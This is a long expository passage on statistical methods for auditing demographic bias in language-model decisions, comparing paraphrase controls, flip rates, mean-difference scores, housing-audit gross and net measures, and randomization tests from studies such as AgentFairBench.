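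Causal inference offers several remedies. An auditor can define the edit more precisely, or vary the wording and check that the effect stays the same, as Gaebler and colleagues did with twenty names per group. Yang and colleagues measured how much answers shift when only the wording changes, then checked whether the demographic edit shifts them more.

### A paraphrase of equal length

For each prompt, Yang and colleagues calculate the percentage of tokens that the demographic edit changes. They ask GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to reword the original prompt by changing the same percentage of tokens without altering its meaning. GPT-5.2 has 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If it fails, they generally keep the closest attempt that does not exceed the target. In one prompt of 58 tokens, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase also changed only one,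 turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

The paraphrase has to be about as long an edit as the demographic change it is compared with, because longer edits change more answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they changed 60%. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless compared with a long paraphrase, and an extensive rewrite would look influential compared with a very short one.

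Yang and colleagues then compare the two edits prompt by prompt:

D = d(original, demographic edit) − d(original, paraphrase)

The term d measures how far apart the model's answers to two prompts are. It could be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, which is 0 when the model gives both prompts the same probabilities of yes and no, and 1 when it gives yes a probability of 1 for one prompt and 0 for the other. If the average of D is above zero by more than chance would produce, the demographic edit changes answers more than the paraphrase does. Pairing helps because any edit can change the answer to a borderline prompt, and such a prompt affects both terms in the subtraction.

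The researchers make the same comparison with the flip rate, the share of matched pairs in which the two versions receive different decisions, regardless of which group gains. They also use three other measures of how much answers change or agree.

A weaker control is to rerun the prompt unchanged. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so they sometimes contradict themselves. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen invented clinical cases repeatedly through six models. Two runs of the same case led to different actions 8.7% of the time with their main model, and between 2.5% and 23.7% across all six. A flip rate of 8% between Black and White patients could therefore come entirely from randomness. But rerunning a prompt measures only that randomness. With it turned off, three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer never contradicted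 themselves, though such a model could still give a different answer to every rewording.

### What the controls found

The figures of 14.9% and 14.1% are for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Yang and colleagues tested it on 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender was clinically relevant. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). So gender itself had some effect on the larger model, but it accounted for much less than the full 7.4%.

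The researchers also re-examined MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions. It has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the language more hesitant or more colourful. The researchers compared each edit with the paraphrase on two Llama models, using five measures, for a total of 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, 5 were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model and none for gender.

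Compared with reruns of the unchanged prompts, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed answers by more than the models' randomness could explain, including two gender swaps on the larger model. Twelve of those 14, including both gender swaps, did not change answers significantly more than the paraphrase did. Part of this difference may be statistical, because the two tests measured changes differently and the paraphrase test was stricter.

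Other audits with control edits report similar results. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on hypothetical decisions in ten fields, including hiring and lending. Changing punctuation or replacing a word with a synonym flipped about 5% of decisions, while changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.2% on average. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) examines a diagnostic for name bias in search systems. The diagnostic's value was 1.36 when a name from the audit replaced a person's name, and 1.37 when it replaced words that were not a name. A high value therefore doesn't show that a system is reacting to a person's identity.

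### The re-analysis of the Tamkin benchmark

Yang and colleagues also applied their control to Tamkin and colleagues' 70 decision templates, using the version that states the applicant's identity. They compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 other applicants, each differing from him only in race, gender or age, and wrote a length-matched paraphrase for each of the 980 comparisons. They tested two Llama 3.1 models instead of Claude 2.0. The table shows some of the results for the larger, 70-billion-parameter model.

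| Difference from the 60-year-old white man | Mean shift in log-odds of yes | Smallest p-value of the five measures |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1.00 | 0.032 |
| Native American | +0.89 | 0.089 |
| Hispanic | +0.77 | 0.161 |
| Non-binary | +0.70 | 0.161 |
| Female | +0.33 | 0.048 |
| Aged 20 | +0.06 | 0.007 |
| Aged 100 | −0.72 | 0.044 |

The raw shifts are large and similar to those Tamkin and colleagues found. But Yang and colleagues made 14 comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, and none met that threshold on either model. They concluded that the demographic signal was statistically indistinguishable from the model's response to a paraphrase of the same size.

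The p-values test something other than the mean shifts beside them. The smallest p-value is for 20-year-olds, whose mean shift was almost zero, while Hispanic applicants have one of the largest despite a mean shift of +0.77. All five measures capture how much the answers changed or how often they agreed, but not which applicant gained, which is what a mean-difference score depends on.

### Why the direction matters

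Suppose an auditor asks a model ten questions, and the model is undecided on each, with log-odds of 0. The auditor then changes the applicant's group label and, separately, paraphrases the original prompt.

| Edit | Shift in log-odds on each question | Mean shift | Mean size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group label | +0.8, +1.2, +0.9, +1.1, +0.7, +1.3, +1.0, +1.0, +0.9, +1.1 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1, −0.9, −1.2, +1.0, +0.8, −1.1, +1.3, −1.0, +1.0, −1.0 | 0.00 | 1.04 |

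The paraphrase moves the answers slightly more than the label does, so a test that ignores direction shows no special sensitivity to the label. But the label helps the applicant on all ten questions, while the paraphrase helps on five and hurts on five. Subtracting the paraphrase's shift from the label's on each question gives an average difference of +1.00 (paired t-test, p ≈ 0.03), so the score reflects a real effect of the label.

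In the example, the label has nearly the same effect everywhere. In practice a label would probably also cause some random changes, and the steady shift would then make its changes a little larger than the paraphrase's. This difference can be very hard to detect. Suppose the probability of a yes is 0.50 for every reference applicant and 0.60 for every applicant in the group of interest. The score is +0.10, which is a large gap. Two runs for the same reference applicant disagree 50% of the time, and so do two runs for applicants from different groups (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50), so the flip rate doesn't rise. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive that when the probability of a yes shifts by δ, the disagreement rate between the groups exceeds the average of the rates within each group by only δ², which is 0.01 for a shift of 0.10.

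They also simulated 300 cases in which a demographic cue raised the probability of an action by 0.10 every time, and 300 in which it raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half. The flip rates were nearly the same, at 12.2% and 11.7%. A signed test, which counts how many flips go each way, detected the consistent shift in 94% of simulations and the mixed one in 5%.

The same pattern occurs in real data. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in the styles of people of different ages, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. The three audited systems gave two versions of the same complaint different decisions about a monetary remedy between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. The gaps between groups were at most 0.5 percentage points, but complaints in older, college-educated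 and higher-status styles reliably received slightly more generous remedies, including among complaints that Priest had set aside for a final test.

A low demographic flip rate can also coexist with a meaningful gap between groups, so Basu and Chakraborty's result is weaker evidence of broadly effective safeguards against demographic bias than they suggest. With a 2.2% flip rate, the gap could be anywhere from zero, if the flips were evenly divided, to 2.2 percentage points, if they all favoured one group. The larger figure is about the same as the racial gap that Kline and colleagues found among American employers.

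The null result on the Tamkin benchmark therefore refutes the inference that large changes in Llama's answers are enough to show a special sensitivity to race or gender. It doesn't refute the claim that the labels moved decisions in a consistent direction, because none of the tests examined direction. As Yang and colleagues point out, it also doesn't refute the findings about Claude 2.0. They argue that insensitive measures can't explain the null result, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence detected moderate effects well in their simulations. But those simulations drew the demographic effects from a distribution with a mean of zero, so they show how well the measure detects scattered effects and provide little evidence about how well it detects a consistent shift in one direction.

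### A test that would settle it

Yang and colleagues ran a signed test on another dataset, Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender in each biography and compared the effect with that of a length-matched paraphrase. Their regression coded a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1. With the larger model, making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49, a result that chance alone would almost never produce. That shift would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.38. Few of the biographies were such close calls, so the gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. An auditor who counted only changed answers might have dismissed a clear directional bias.

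The researchers did not use this regression on the Tamkin benchmark. They explain that it applies less directly when every applicant is compared with a single reference profile. A simpler test would work, however, and they already have the data for it, since they recorded the log-odds for the reference applicant, the changed applicant and the paraphrase. For each of the 70 scenarios, the calculation is:

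(changed applicant − reference) − (paraphrase − reference)

A two-sided paired t-test would test whether the average difference is zero. If the paraphrases have no average effect, the +1.00 shift for Black applicants would be significant even at the corrected threshold, provided the standard deviation of the differences is below about 2.8.

The paraphrases may have an average effect, though. Yang and colleagues also repeated a study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, using signed tests. After correction for multiple testing, changing the patient's race or gender significantly shifted the average probability of refusing treatment in 5 of 28 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 18 of 28. Paraphrase noise therefore doesn't always cancel, perhaps because a model that writes all the paraphrases changes their style in the same way.

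How an auditor should interpret the subtraction depends on the direction of the swaps. In Bias-in-Bios, half the swaps went in each direction, so any general drift from paraphrasing cancelled out. On the Tamkin benchmark, every comparison starts from the same white man, so a drift in the paraphrases would look like an effect of the label. The auditor should therefore report the mean shift from the paraphrases alone and try more than one kind of control edit. The auditor could also reword the whole prompt in the same way for every group. Tamkin and colleagues did this, and the signs of their scores did not change.

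The test also needs to be two-sided. In a second analysis of the pain-treatment cases, Yang and colleagues tested only whether models treated non-White patients worse. For Black patients and GPT-2 Large, the shift relative to the paraphrase was +0.117 in the patients' favour, with a p-value of 0.999. A test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.001. The shift may still be paraphrase drift, because it was only +0.034, and not significant, when the control was an irrelevant sentence added to the prompt. But a one-sided test would also miss a real preference for Black applicants, which is what most recent hiring audits have found.

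*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example of a signed control. The researchers added "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" to descriptions of people in a test of social bias, and measured the change in five models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. The average changes were +0.025 for "White", +0.102 for "Black" and −0.008 for "standing". Subtracting the last figure leaves +0.033 and +0.110, so the effect of "Black" is not simply the effect of adding a word. However, two of the five models barely reacted to "Black" after this subtraction, and the study measured accuracy on a bias test rather than decisions about applicants.

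Even a signed test with a good control can't fully separate the effect of a group from the effect of the words that describe it. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024) found that models misread positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences mentioned White people than when they mentioned other groups. The paper suggests that this may be an artefact, because American writers often mention that someone is Black but not that someone is White, which makes "White president" an unusual phrase. If unusual phrases make a model less favourable, they will lower the score of a White reference applicant in every scenario. The resulting bias will always have the same sign, and paraphrasing won't remove it if the word "White" stays.

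This could explain some of the positive shifts for the four non-white groups on the Tamkin benchmark. It can't explain the shifts for women and non-binary people, because both applicants in those comparisons are described as white. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 with names instead of labels, which avoids the unusual phrase, the preference for Black applicants was much smaller. But a name is a weaker signal of race than the word "Black", so the smaller score doesn't show how much of the original was an artefact.

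## The case that an average hides unequal treatment

Suppose a model compares 100 matched pairs of applications from groups A and B. It picks the applicant from A in 30 pairs, picks the applicant from B in 30, and ties the other 40. The mean-difference score is (30 − 30)/100 = 0, but the model treated the applicants unequally in 60 pairs, a flip rate of 60%.

Stable preferences in opposite directions could produce this result. If a model prefers women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, an audit with equal numbers of each job can give a score of 0. But a man who loses a nursing job to an otherwise identical woman does not benefit when another man gains an engineering job. The same kind of cancellation made GPT-3.5 look nearly neutral on race in An and colleagues' audit. Auditors can detect it by calculating a separate score for each job or subgroup, but they have to guess which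 division matters, which they don't have to do with a flip rate.

However, a model that answered at random could produce the same counts without anyone losing a job because of their group. American housing researchers debated how to distinguish these two situations long before anyone audited a language model.

### Gross and net measures in housing tests

Since 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has measured housing discrimination about once a decade with paired tests. In each test, a white tester and a minority tester with equivalent finances and family circumstances separately ask an agent about the same advertised home. In *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*, Turner, Ross and colleagues (2002) reported on 4,600 such tests and gave two main figures for each kind of treatment. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the white tester did better.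 The net measure is the gross measure minus the share in which the minority tester did better.

The net measure is a mean-difference score with its sign reversed, since it subtracts the minority result from the white one.

The gross and net measures can differ widely. In HUD's 2012 tests pairing white and Black renters, agents told the white tester about more homes in 27.5% of tests, told the Black tester about more in 18.5%, and treated both equally in 54%, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *Minority Renters Face Discrimination in Housing Search*. The gross measure is therefore 27.5%, the net measure is 9 percentage points, and the flip rate is 46%. For the number of homes that agents showed the testers, the gross measure was 16.9% and the net measure was 2.8 points.

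Turner and colleagues treated the gross measure as an upper estimate of discrimination and the net measure as a lower one. A little algebra explains why. Suppose that race leads agents to favour the white tester in a share w of tests and the minority tester in a share m, and that chance favours each of them in a further share r. Then:

gross = w + r

net = (w + r) − (m + r) = w − m

The gross measure overstates w because it includes chance differences in treatment. The net measure removes these, but it also subtracts m, the tests in which agents favoured the minority tester because of race, so it equals w only if m is zero.

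Steering is a reason to doubt that m is zero. An agent who shows white buyers homes in white neighbourhoods and Black buyers homes in Black neighbourhoods withholds some homes from both. Pitingolo and Ross (2015) explain in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* that the net measure is too small if agents steer white customers away from particular homes.

Defenders of the net measure reply that r is large. Someone may rent the apartment between the two visits, or the agent may forget about a vacancy. The gross measure could therefore be high even if no agent cared about race. The statistical annex to HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* also points out that testing the gross measure against zero isn't useful, because a single test that favours the white tester proves that the probability of such a result is above zero. Auditors can usefully test the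 net measure by checking whether the unequal pairs favour one group more often than chance would explain.

HUD's researchers then tried to measure the effect of chance directly. In Baltimore and Miami, they sent three testers to each advertised home, two of whom were the same race. Race can't explain differences in how those two were treated, so these differences show how often chance alone produces unequal treatment. For most outcomes, they were about as common as tests that favoured the minority tester, which suggests that m was small and the net measure was roughly right.

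There were exceptions. Agents invited the Black renter but not the white one to fill out an application in 24.6% of comparisons, against a corresponding rate of 15.5% for testers of the same race. Some agents therefore seem to have favoured Black renters systematically. When testers asked whether the advertised home was available, agents favoured the Black renter in 7.0% of comparisons, below the corresponding rate of 12.7% for testers of the same race. HUD suggests that agents may have taken more care to be consistent when customers of different races visited in quick succession.

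The samples were small, but Pitingolo and Ross conclude that the three-person tests gave no evidence that the net measure understates discrimination. In sales tests, the gross measure was often 30 to 40 points above the net measure, and steering was far too rare to explain the gap. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) gave gross measures less emphasis because 25 years of analysis suggested that they contained a lot of random variation.

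The same algebra applies to a language model, with the model's randomness and its sensitivity to wording in place of r. Rerunning a prompt, or replacing one White name with another, serves the same purpose as HUD's third tester and costs almost nothing. A flip rate of 60% between groups is therefore evidence of hidden unequal treatment only if the flip rate within each group is lower.

### How qualifications can reverse the sign

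A score also depends on which applications the auditor writes. In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that how qualified the applicants are can determine the sign of the result, even if every pair is perfectly matched. In *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), Heckman concluded that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists.

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets out the argument formally. An employer interviews applicants who seem productive enough to meet a standard, c. Part of an applicant's productivity, q, is visible on the résumé. The rest is hidden, and the employer believes that it averages zero in both groups but varies more in one than in the other. If the hidden part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the interview rate is:

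interview rate = Φ( (q − penalty − c) / σ )

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The penalty is how much the employer marks down Black applicants because of their race, and is zero for White applicants.

Suppose σ is 1.5 for White applicants and 1.0 for Black applicants. The auditor sends weak résumés, with q one unit below the standard, and strong résumés, with q one unit above it.

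| Résumés | Penalty | Black interview rate | White interview rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | none | 15.9% | 25.2% | −0.09 |
| Strong | none | 84.1% | 74.8% | +0.09 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 9.1% | 25.2% | −0.16 |
| Strong | 0.33 | 74.8% | 74.8% | 0.00 |

An applicant with a weak résumé needs an unusually good hidden part to meet the standard, and the employer expects hidden parts that good to be more common in the group that varies more. An applicant with a strong résumé falls below the standard only if the hidden part is unusually bad, which is also more common in that group. The score is therefore negative for weak résumés and positive for strong ones, even though the employer imposes no penalty. If the employer did impose a penalty of 0.33, an audit that used only strong résumés would give a score of exactly 0.

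Neumark's remedy is to vary the applicants' qualifications and compare how strongly each group's interview rate responds. The auditor first converts the rates back into standard deviations by reversing Φ. In the example with a penalty, the Black rates of 9.1% and 74.8% become −1.33 and +0.67, a rise of 2.00, while the White rates of 25.2% and 74.8% become −0.67 and +0.67, a rise of 1.33. The résumés improved by the same amount in both groups, so the hidden standard deviation must be 1.5 times as large for White applicants as for Black applicants. Midway between the weak and strong résumés, where q equals the standard, the White figure is 0 and the Black figure is −0.33. The difference reflects the penalty, which was hidden when the strong résumés received equal interview rates.

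The calculation relies on the threshold rule, the normal distribution and the assumption that a given qualification adds equally to perceived productivity in both groups. An employer who gave a Black applicant less credit for the same degree would violate this last assumption. The auditor can partly check it if the résumés vary in several ways, because each qualification should imply the same ratio of standard deviations if the assumption holds.

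A mean-difference score still has a causal reading under this argument. In the first row of the table, a Black applicant with a weak résumé loses 9 percentage points because of the name, and guessing productivity from race is still disparate treatment. But the argument does mean that a score from one level of qualification may not apply at another. It also gives another example of cancellation, since an audit with equal numbers of weak and strong résumés and no penalty would give a score of 0.

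The sign could reverse in the same way if a language model's approval rate rose more steeply with qualifications for one group than for another, whether or not the model has beliefs about hidden productivity. Auditors can check for this by reporting a score for each level of qualification. Baldwin did this with four totals of correct answers, and GPT-3.5 favoured the Black student at all four.

### Small gaps at a cut-off

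A related problem arises with selective employers, who hire only from the top of the distribution. Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution in each group, and the group of interest averages 0.1 standard deviations lower than the reference group. If half of the reference group passes the cut-off, 46% of the group of interest does too, for a selection ratio of 0.92. If only 5% of the reference group passes, about 4% of the group of interest does, and the ratio falls to 0.81, barely above the four-fifths threshold that American regulators use.

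The table also includes a case in which both groups have the same average, but the standard deviation of the scores is 10% smaller in the group of interest.

| Share of reference group admitted | Selection ratio, average 0.1 SD lower | Selection ratio, same average but 10% less spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.49 |

In the last column, the mean-difference score is exactly 0 at every cut-off, but members of the group of interest are about half as likely to be admitted at the most selective one. Converting the model's scores to yes-or-no decisions before averaging only partly solves the problem, because the gap in admission rates can shrink while the relative disadvantage grows. When the group's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower, this happens as the gap falls from 4 percentage points at the 50% cut-off to 0.2 points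 at the 1% cut-off. An auditor should therefore apply the employer's own cut-off and report both admission rates.

In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested whether average gaps predict who gets selected. They had ten models score candidates for four jobs, using résumés with names from eight combinations of race and gender. They then simulated an employer who repeatedly drew one candidate from each group and accepted those with the highest scores. In a second task, they had the models grade English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries, then selected those with the highest grades.

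The average gap between groups correlated strongly with the gap in selection rates for essays (0.89), but for résumés the correlation was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. Some groups had an average score almost identical to that of White men but a larger gap in selection than groups whose averages differed more. Ranking the models for fairness by their average gaps often placed more biased models above less biased ones.

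The shape of the distributions may explain the difference between the tasks. The essay scores were fairly symmetrical, but most résumé scores were near the top and a few were extremely low. Suppose a model gives five candidates from group A scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.58, and gives each of five candidates from group B a score of 0.96. Group A has the lower average, 0.90 against 0.96, because of one low score. But if one candidate from each group competes for each job, group A wins four of the five jobs.

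Cyberey and colleagues recommend the rank-biserial correlation instead. The auditor pairs every candidate from one group with every candidate from the other, records which has the higher score, and subtracts the share of pairings the first group loses from the share it wins. In the example, group A wins 20 of the 25 pairings and loses 5, so the result is +0.60. This measure's correlation with the selection gap was 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays.

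The rank-biserial correlation is itself a mean-difference score, although the paper presents it as an alternative to average-based metrics. It averages +1 for each win and −1 for each loss, as in a paired choice. The evidence therefore counts against averaging a model's raw scores, and somewhat in favour of averaging wins and losses. The evidence is weaker for real hiring, because the researchers calculated both the metrics and the simulated selections from the same model scores.

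Even a measure based on ranks can mislead if only the first place counts. In Murray, Kim and colleagues' *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (2025), three models allocated 20 donated kidneys, choosing a recipient for each from 15 real patients in American transplant records. Without blood type, height and weight, Gemini placed more Black patients high in its full rankings than it did with all the information. But when it had to choose a single recipient, it chose Black patients less often without those details. The patients were not matched pairs, so the results don't isolate the effect of race, but they show that a model can rank a group higher without giving it more kidneys.

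### Flip rates and ranges across several groups

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by some of the researchers behind *Instability Floors*, uses measures in which opposite differences can't cancel out. It starts with invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients that contain no demographic details. Each profile then gets six versions, with White, Black and Hispanic names for men and women. A model sees one version at a time and gives a decision, such as whether to advance a job applicant, and a score, such as a rating from 0 to 100.

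With six versions of each profile, there are two ways to define a flip rate. The pairwise rate is the share of profiles where one group's decision differs from the reference group's, here White men. The unanimity rate is the share where the six decisions are not all the same. For scores, Morla and colleagues subtract the lowest of the six from the highest and average this range over the profiles. Because a range is never negative, a profile where Black women score higher can't offset one where White men do.

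For the same reason, a range is above zero whenever the model's answers vary at all, so the auditor has to compare it with the variation that would occur without bias. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the six-group range with the average difference between two runs of the same prompt. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. They later realised that almost all of this gap arose because the range of six numbers tends to be larger than the difference between two.

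The highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. To calculate how much further, take any point x on the scale, and let F(x) be the probability that a random score falls at or below it. The range of k scores covers x unless all k fall at or below it, which has probability F(x)^k, or all k fall above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))^k. Adding up the probability of coverage over the whole scale gives the expected range:

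expected range = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

The expected range of two scores from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is 2σ/√π, or 1.128σ. For six scores it is 2.534σ. A six-group range will therefore be, on average, about 2.25 times a two-run difference even if the names have no effect on the scores. The earlier draft's ratio of 2.4 was close to what noise alone would produce.

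The unanimity flip rate has the same defect. If a model says yes at random 10% of the time, two decisions about the same profile differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Six decisions include at least one disagreement 47% of the time (1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶), which is 2.6 times as often. An auditor could then report that nearly half of all applicants got different decisions depending on their name, when the differences were due only to randomness.

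The inflation grows with the number of groups. *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues, 2024) uses the range of the probability of yes across all 135 combinations of age, gender and race in Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios. On average, the range of 135 draws from the same normal distribution is about 4.6 times the difference between two. Kirsten and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so their figures contain no sampling noise, but small effects of wording would inflate the range in the same way. This matters less for their main comparison, between the same models before and after compression, because the number of groups stayed the same.

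The solution is to calculate what the same statistic would be, with the same number of groups, if there were no bias. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) did this for the decisions of simulated characters who differed in gender, race or politics. They measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest decision rates, then simulated the gaps that would arise if all groups had the same rate. They counted a gap as significant only if it exceeded 95% of the simulated gaps.

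Morla and colleagues now build their comparison from repeated runs of identical prompts, with six random draws instead of two. With the earlier method, 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt were above the noise level. With the corrected method, only 10 were, and most of those came from a model whose outputs varied so little between runs that there was hardly any noise to compare with.

### The randomization test

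A wide range doesn't show whether the same group gets the lowest score each time. Suppose the six versions of every profile receive the scores 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75, so the range is always 5. If White men always get the 70, their average is 70, but if the scores are assigned at random within each profile, every group averages about 72.5.

Morla and colleagues use a randomization test to tell these cases apart. For each profile, a computer shuffles the six group labels among the six scores. It then calculates each group's average over all the profiles, subtracts the lowest average from the highest, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. If the names had no effect, the real labels would be just another shuffle, so the p-value is essentially the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't require normally distributed scores, and because the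 shuffling stays within each profile, differences in applicant strength don't look like group bias.

The test has to use group averages because shuffling the labels doesn't change the range of scores within a profile. If six labels have scores from 70 to 75, the highest is still 75 and the lowest still 70 after every shuffle, so a test based on the range would always give p = 1. Like a mean-difference score, the test therefore detects a consistent advantage or disadvantage but misses preferences that cancel out across profiles.

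### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models: Haiku, Sonnet and Fable from Anthropic, and Llama 3.1 8B. They also varied the prompt, for example by asking the model to decide immediately, to reason first, or to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. The final analysis covers 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, which the paper calls cells. The table shows the four cells that passed the randomization test after correction for multiple testing, followed by the two whose range was reliably above the noise level.

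| Cell | Range divided by noise range (95% interval) | Randomization test, corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, hiring, immediate decision | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.09) | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring, immediate decision | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, imagined debate | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.15) | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, imagined debate | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.12) | 0.042 |
| Llama, hiring, reasoning first | 1.89 (1.46 to 3.17) | 0.667 |
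| Llama, lending, may request information | 2.40 (1.22 to 13.83) | 1.000 |

In the first four cells, White men's names received the lowest average score. The highest-scoring group averaged 1.44 to 2.67 points more, out of 100. The standard deviation of the group effects was only 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation between identical calls, so the range didn't detect them. They could still noticeably affect decisions. When Sonnet decided immediately, it advanced 50.0% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names.

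The direction agrees with most recent hiring audits, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values suggest. The randomization test shows only that the groups differ, and picking out the lowest of six afterwards makes a chance finding more likely. Haiku's results narrowly missed significance in two hiring cells, and in one of them Black men scored lowest, by 4.54 points, the largest gap in the study. When Morla and colleagues split the 24 hiring profiles in half, White men came last in both halves, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Because the benchmark has only five names per group, it can't fully separate the effect of a group from the effect of its names. With so few profiles, it could also have missed moderate effects elsewhere.

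In all four cases, comparing averages revealed a difference that the range did not show, so the results don't support the claim that averages hide bias. The averages failed to reflect a difference only in the two Llama cells at the bottom of the table, where the six scores varied more than expected from noise but no group consistently did better.

Morla and colleagues describe those two results as "scatter rather than disparity". They also advise caution because Llama barely varied between identical calls, which makes the ratio unstable. But cancellation would also produce scatter without a consistent order. Llama might have favoured Black women for some profiles and White men for others, or it might have reacted to individual names in ways that had nothing to do with race or gender. Repeating identical prompts can't distinguish these explanations, because the names stay the same.

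An auditor could tell consistent unequal treatment apart from randomness or quirks of particular names by testing every application twice with different names from the same two groups, such as Latoya and Mary the first time and Tameka and Susan the second. The auditor codes each result as +1, −1 or 0, multiplies the two codes for each application, and averages the products. In the example of 100 pairs with a score of 0, the products would average about 0 if the 60 unequal results came from randomness or name quirks, because the first result would not predict the second. If the decisions favoured group A on the same 30 applications both times and group B on the same other 30, the products would average +0.60.

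## Whether rewording the prompt changes the score

An auditor can also keep the names and applications fixed and rewrite the rest of the prompt. A control edit changes the text for one applicant only. Here both members of every matched pair get the new text, so any effect that it has on both of them equally disappears in the subtraction. The auditor is looking for a difference between two scores:

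change = (group − reference, new wording) − (group − reference, old wording)

Rewording the prompt can make the score larger or smaller without changing which group the decisions favour. It can also reverse the sign, so that an auditor using the other wording would report the opposite bias. Or it can change many individual decisions while the average stays the same, in which case it has only added noise. The difference between scores of +0.01 and −0.01 is usually noise too, even though their signs are opposite.

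Whether the measured bias changes in size can depend on the scale. Huijzer and Chen also ran their audit in Dutch, where GPT-3.5's log-odds score for African-American applicants was 0.380, more than double the 0.157 in English. But GPT-3.5 was much more likely to answer yes in Dutch, so the advantage in probability was slightly smaller, at 3.6 percentage points compared with 3.9 in English.

### Styles and instructions

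In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 70 templates in six styles. One put the question in the first person, one listed the facts in formal bullet points, and one sorted them into pros and cons. Another added emotional sentences such as "This choice is incredibly important." The fifth was sloppy, with typos and missing words. The last added coded hints that the person asking might want to discriminate, such as a wish for a "clean-cut all-American type".

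Claude 2.0 favoured largely the same groups in every style. Emotional phrasing made the scores larger, and the formal bullet points made them smaller. The coded hints were the hardest check because they gave Claude a reason to change its answers, but even they did not reverse the overall pattern. This is good evidence that the direction of the scores did not depend on one particular wording, though it comes from a single old model.

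The researchers also added instructions against discrimination. Two worked especially well. One told Claude that discrimination was illegal, and the other asked it to imagine the profile without any protected characteristics. With either instruction, the average score across seven demographic attributes was about 0.15, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.54, and the new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones.

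That correlation means that the cases Claude had been most willing to approve mostly remained the ones it was most willing to approve, not that 92% of the decisions stayed the same. The correlation would be perfect even if an instruction had lowered every answer by the same amount, so an employer can't use it to determine whether as many applicants would get a yes.

Tamkin and colleagues note that the score varied about as much between styles as between instructions. An employer who tests an instruction with one style of prompt therefore can't assume that the score will be equally low with another. A lower score after adding an instruction is also weak evidence that the model followed it, since a change of style alone can move the score as much. The evidence for the instructions as a group is stronger than the evidence from any single comparison, because a wide range of them moved the scores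 towards zero. A better test would add each instruction to every style and compare its effect with that of an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

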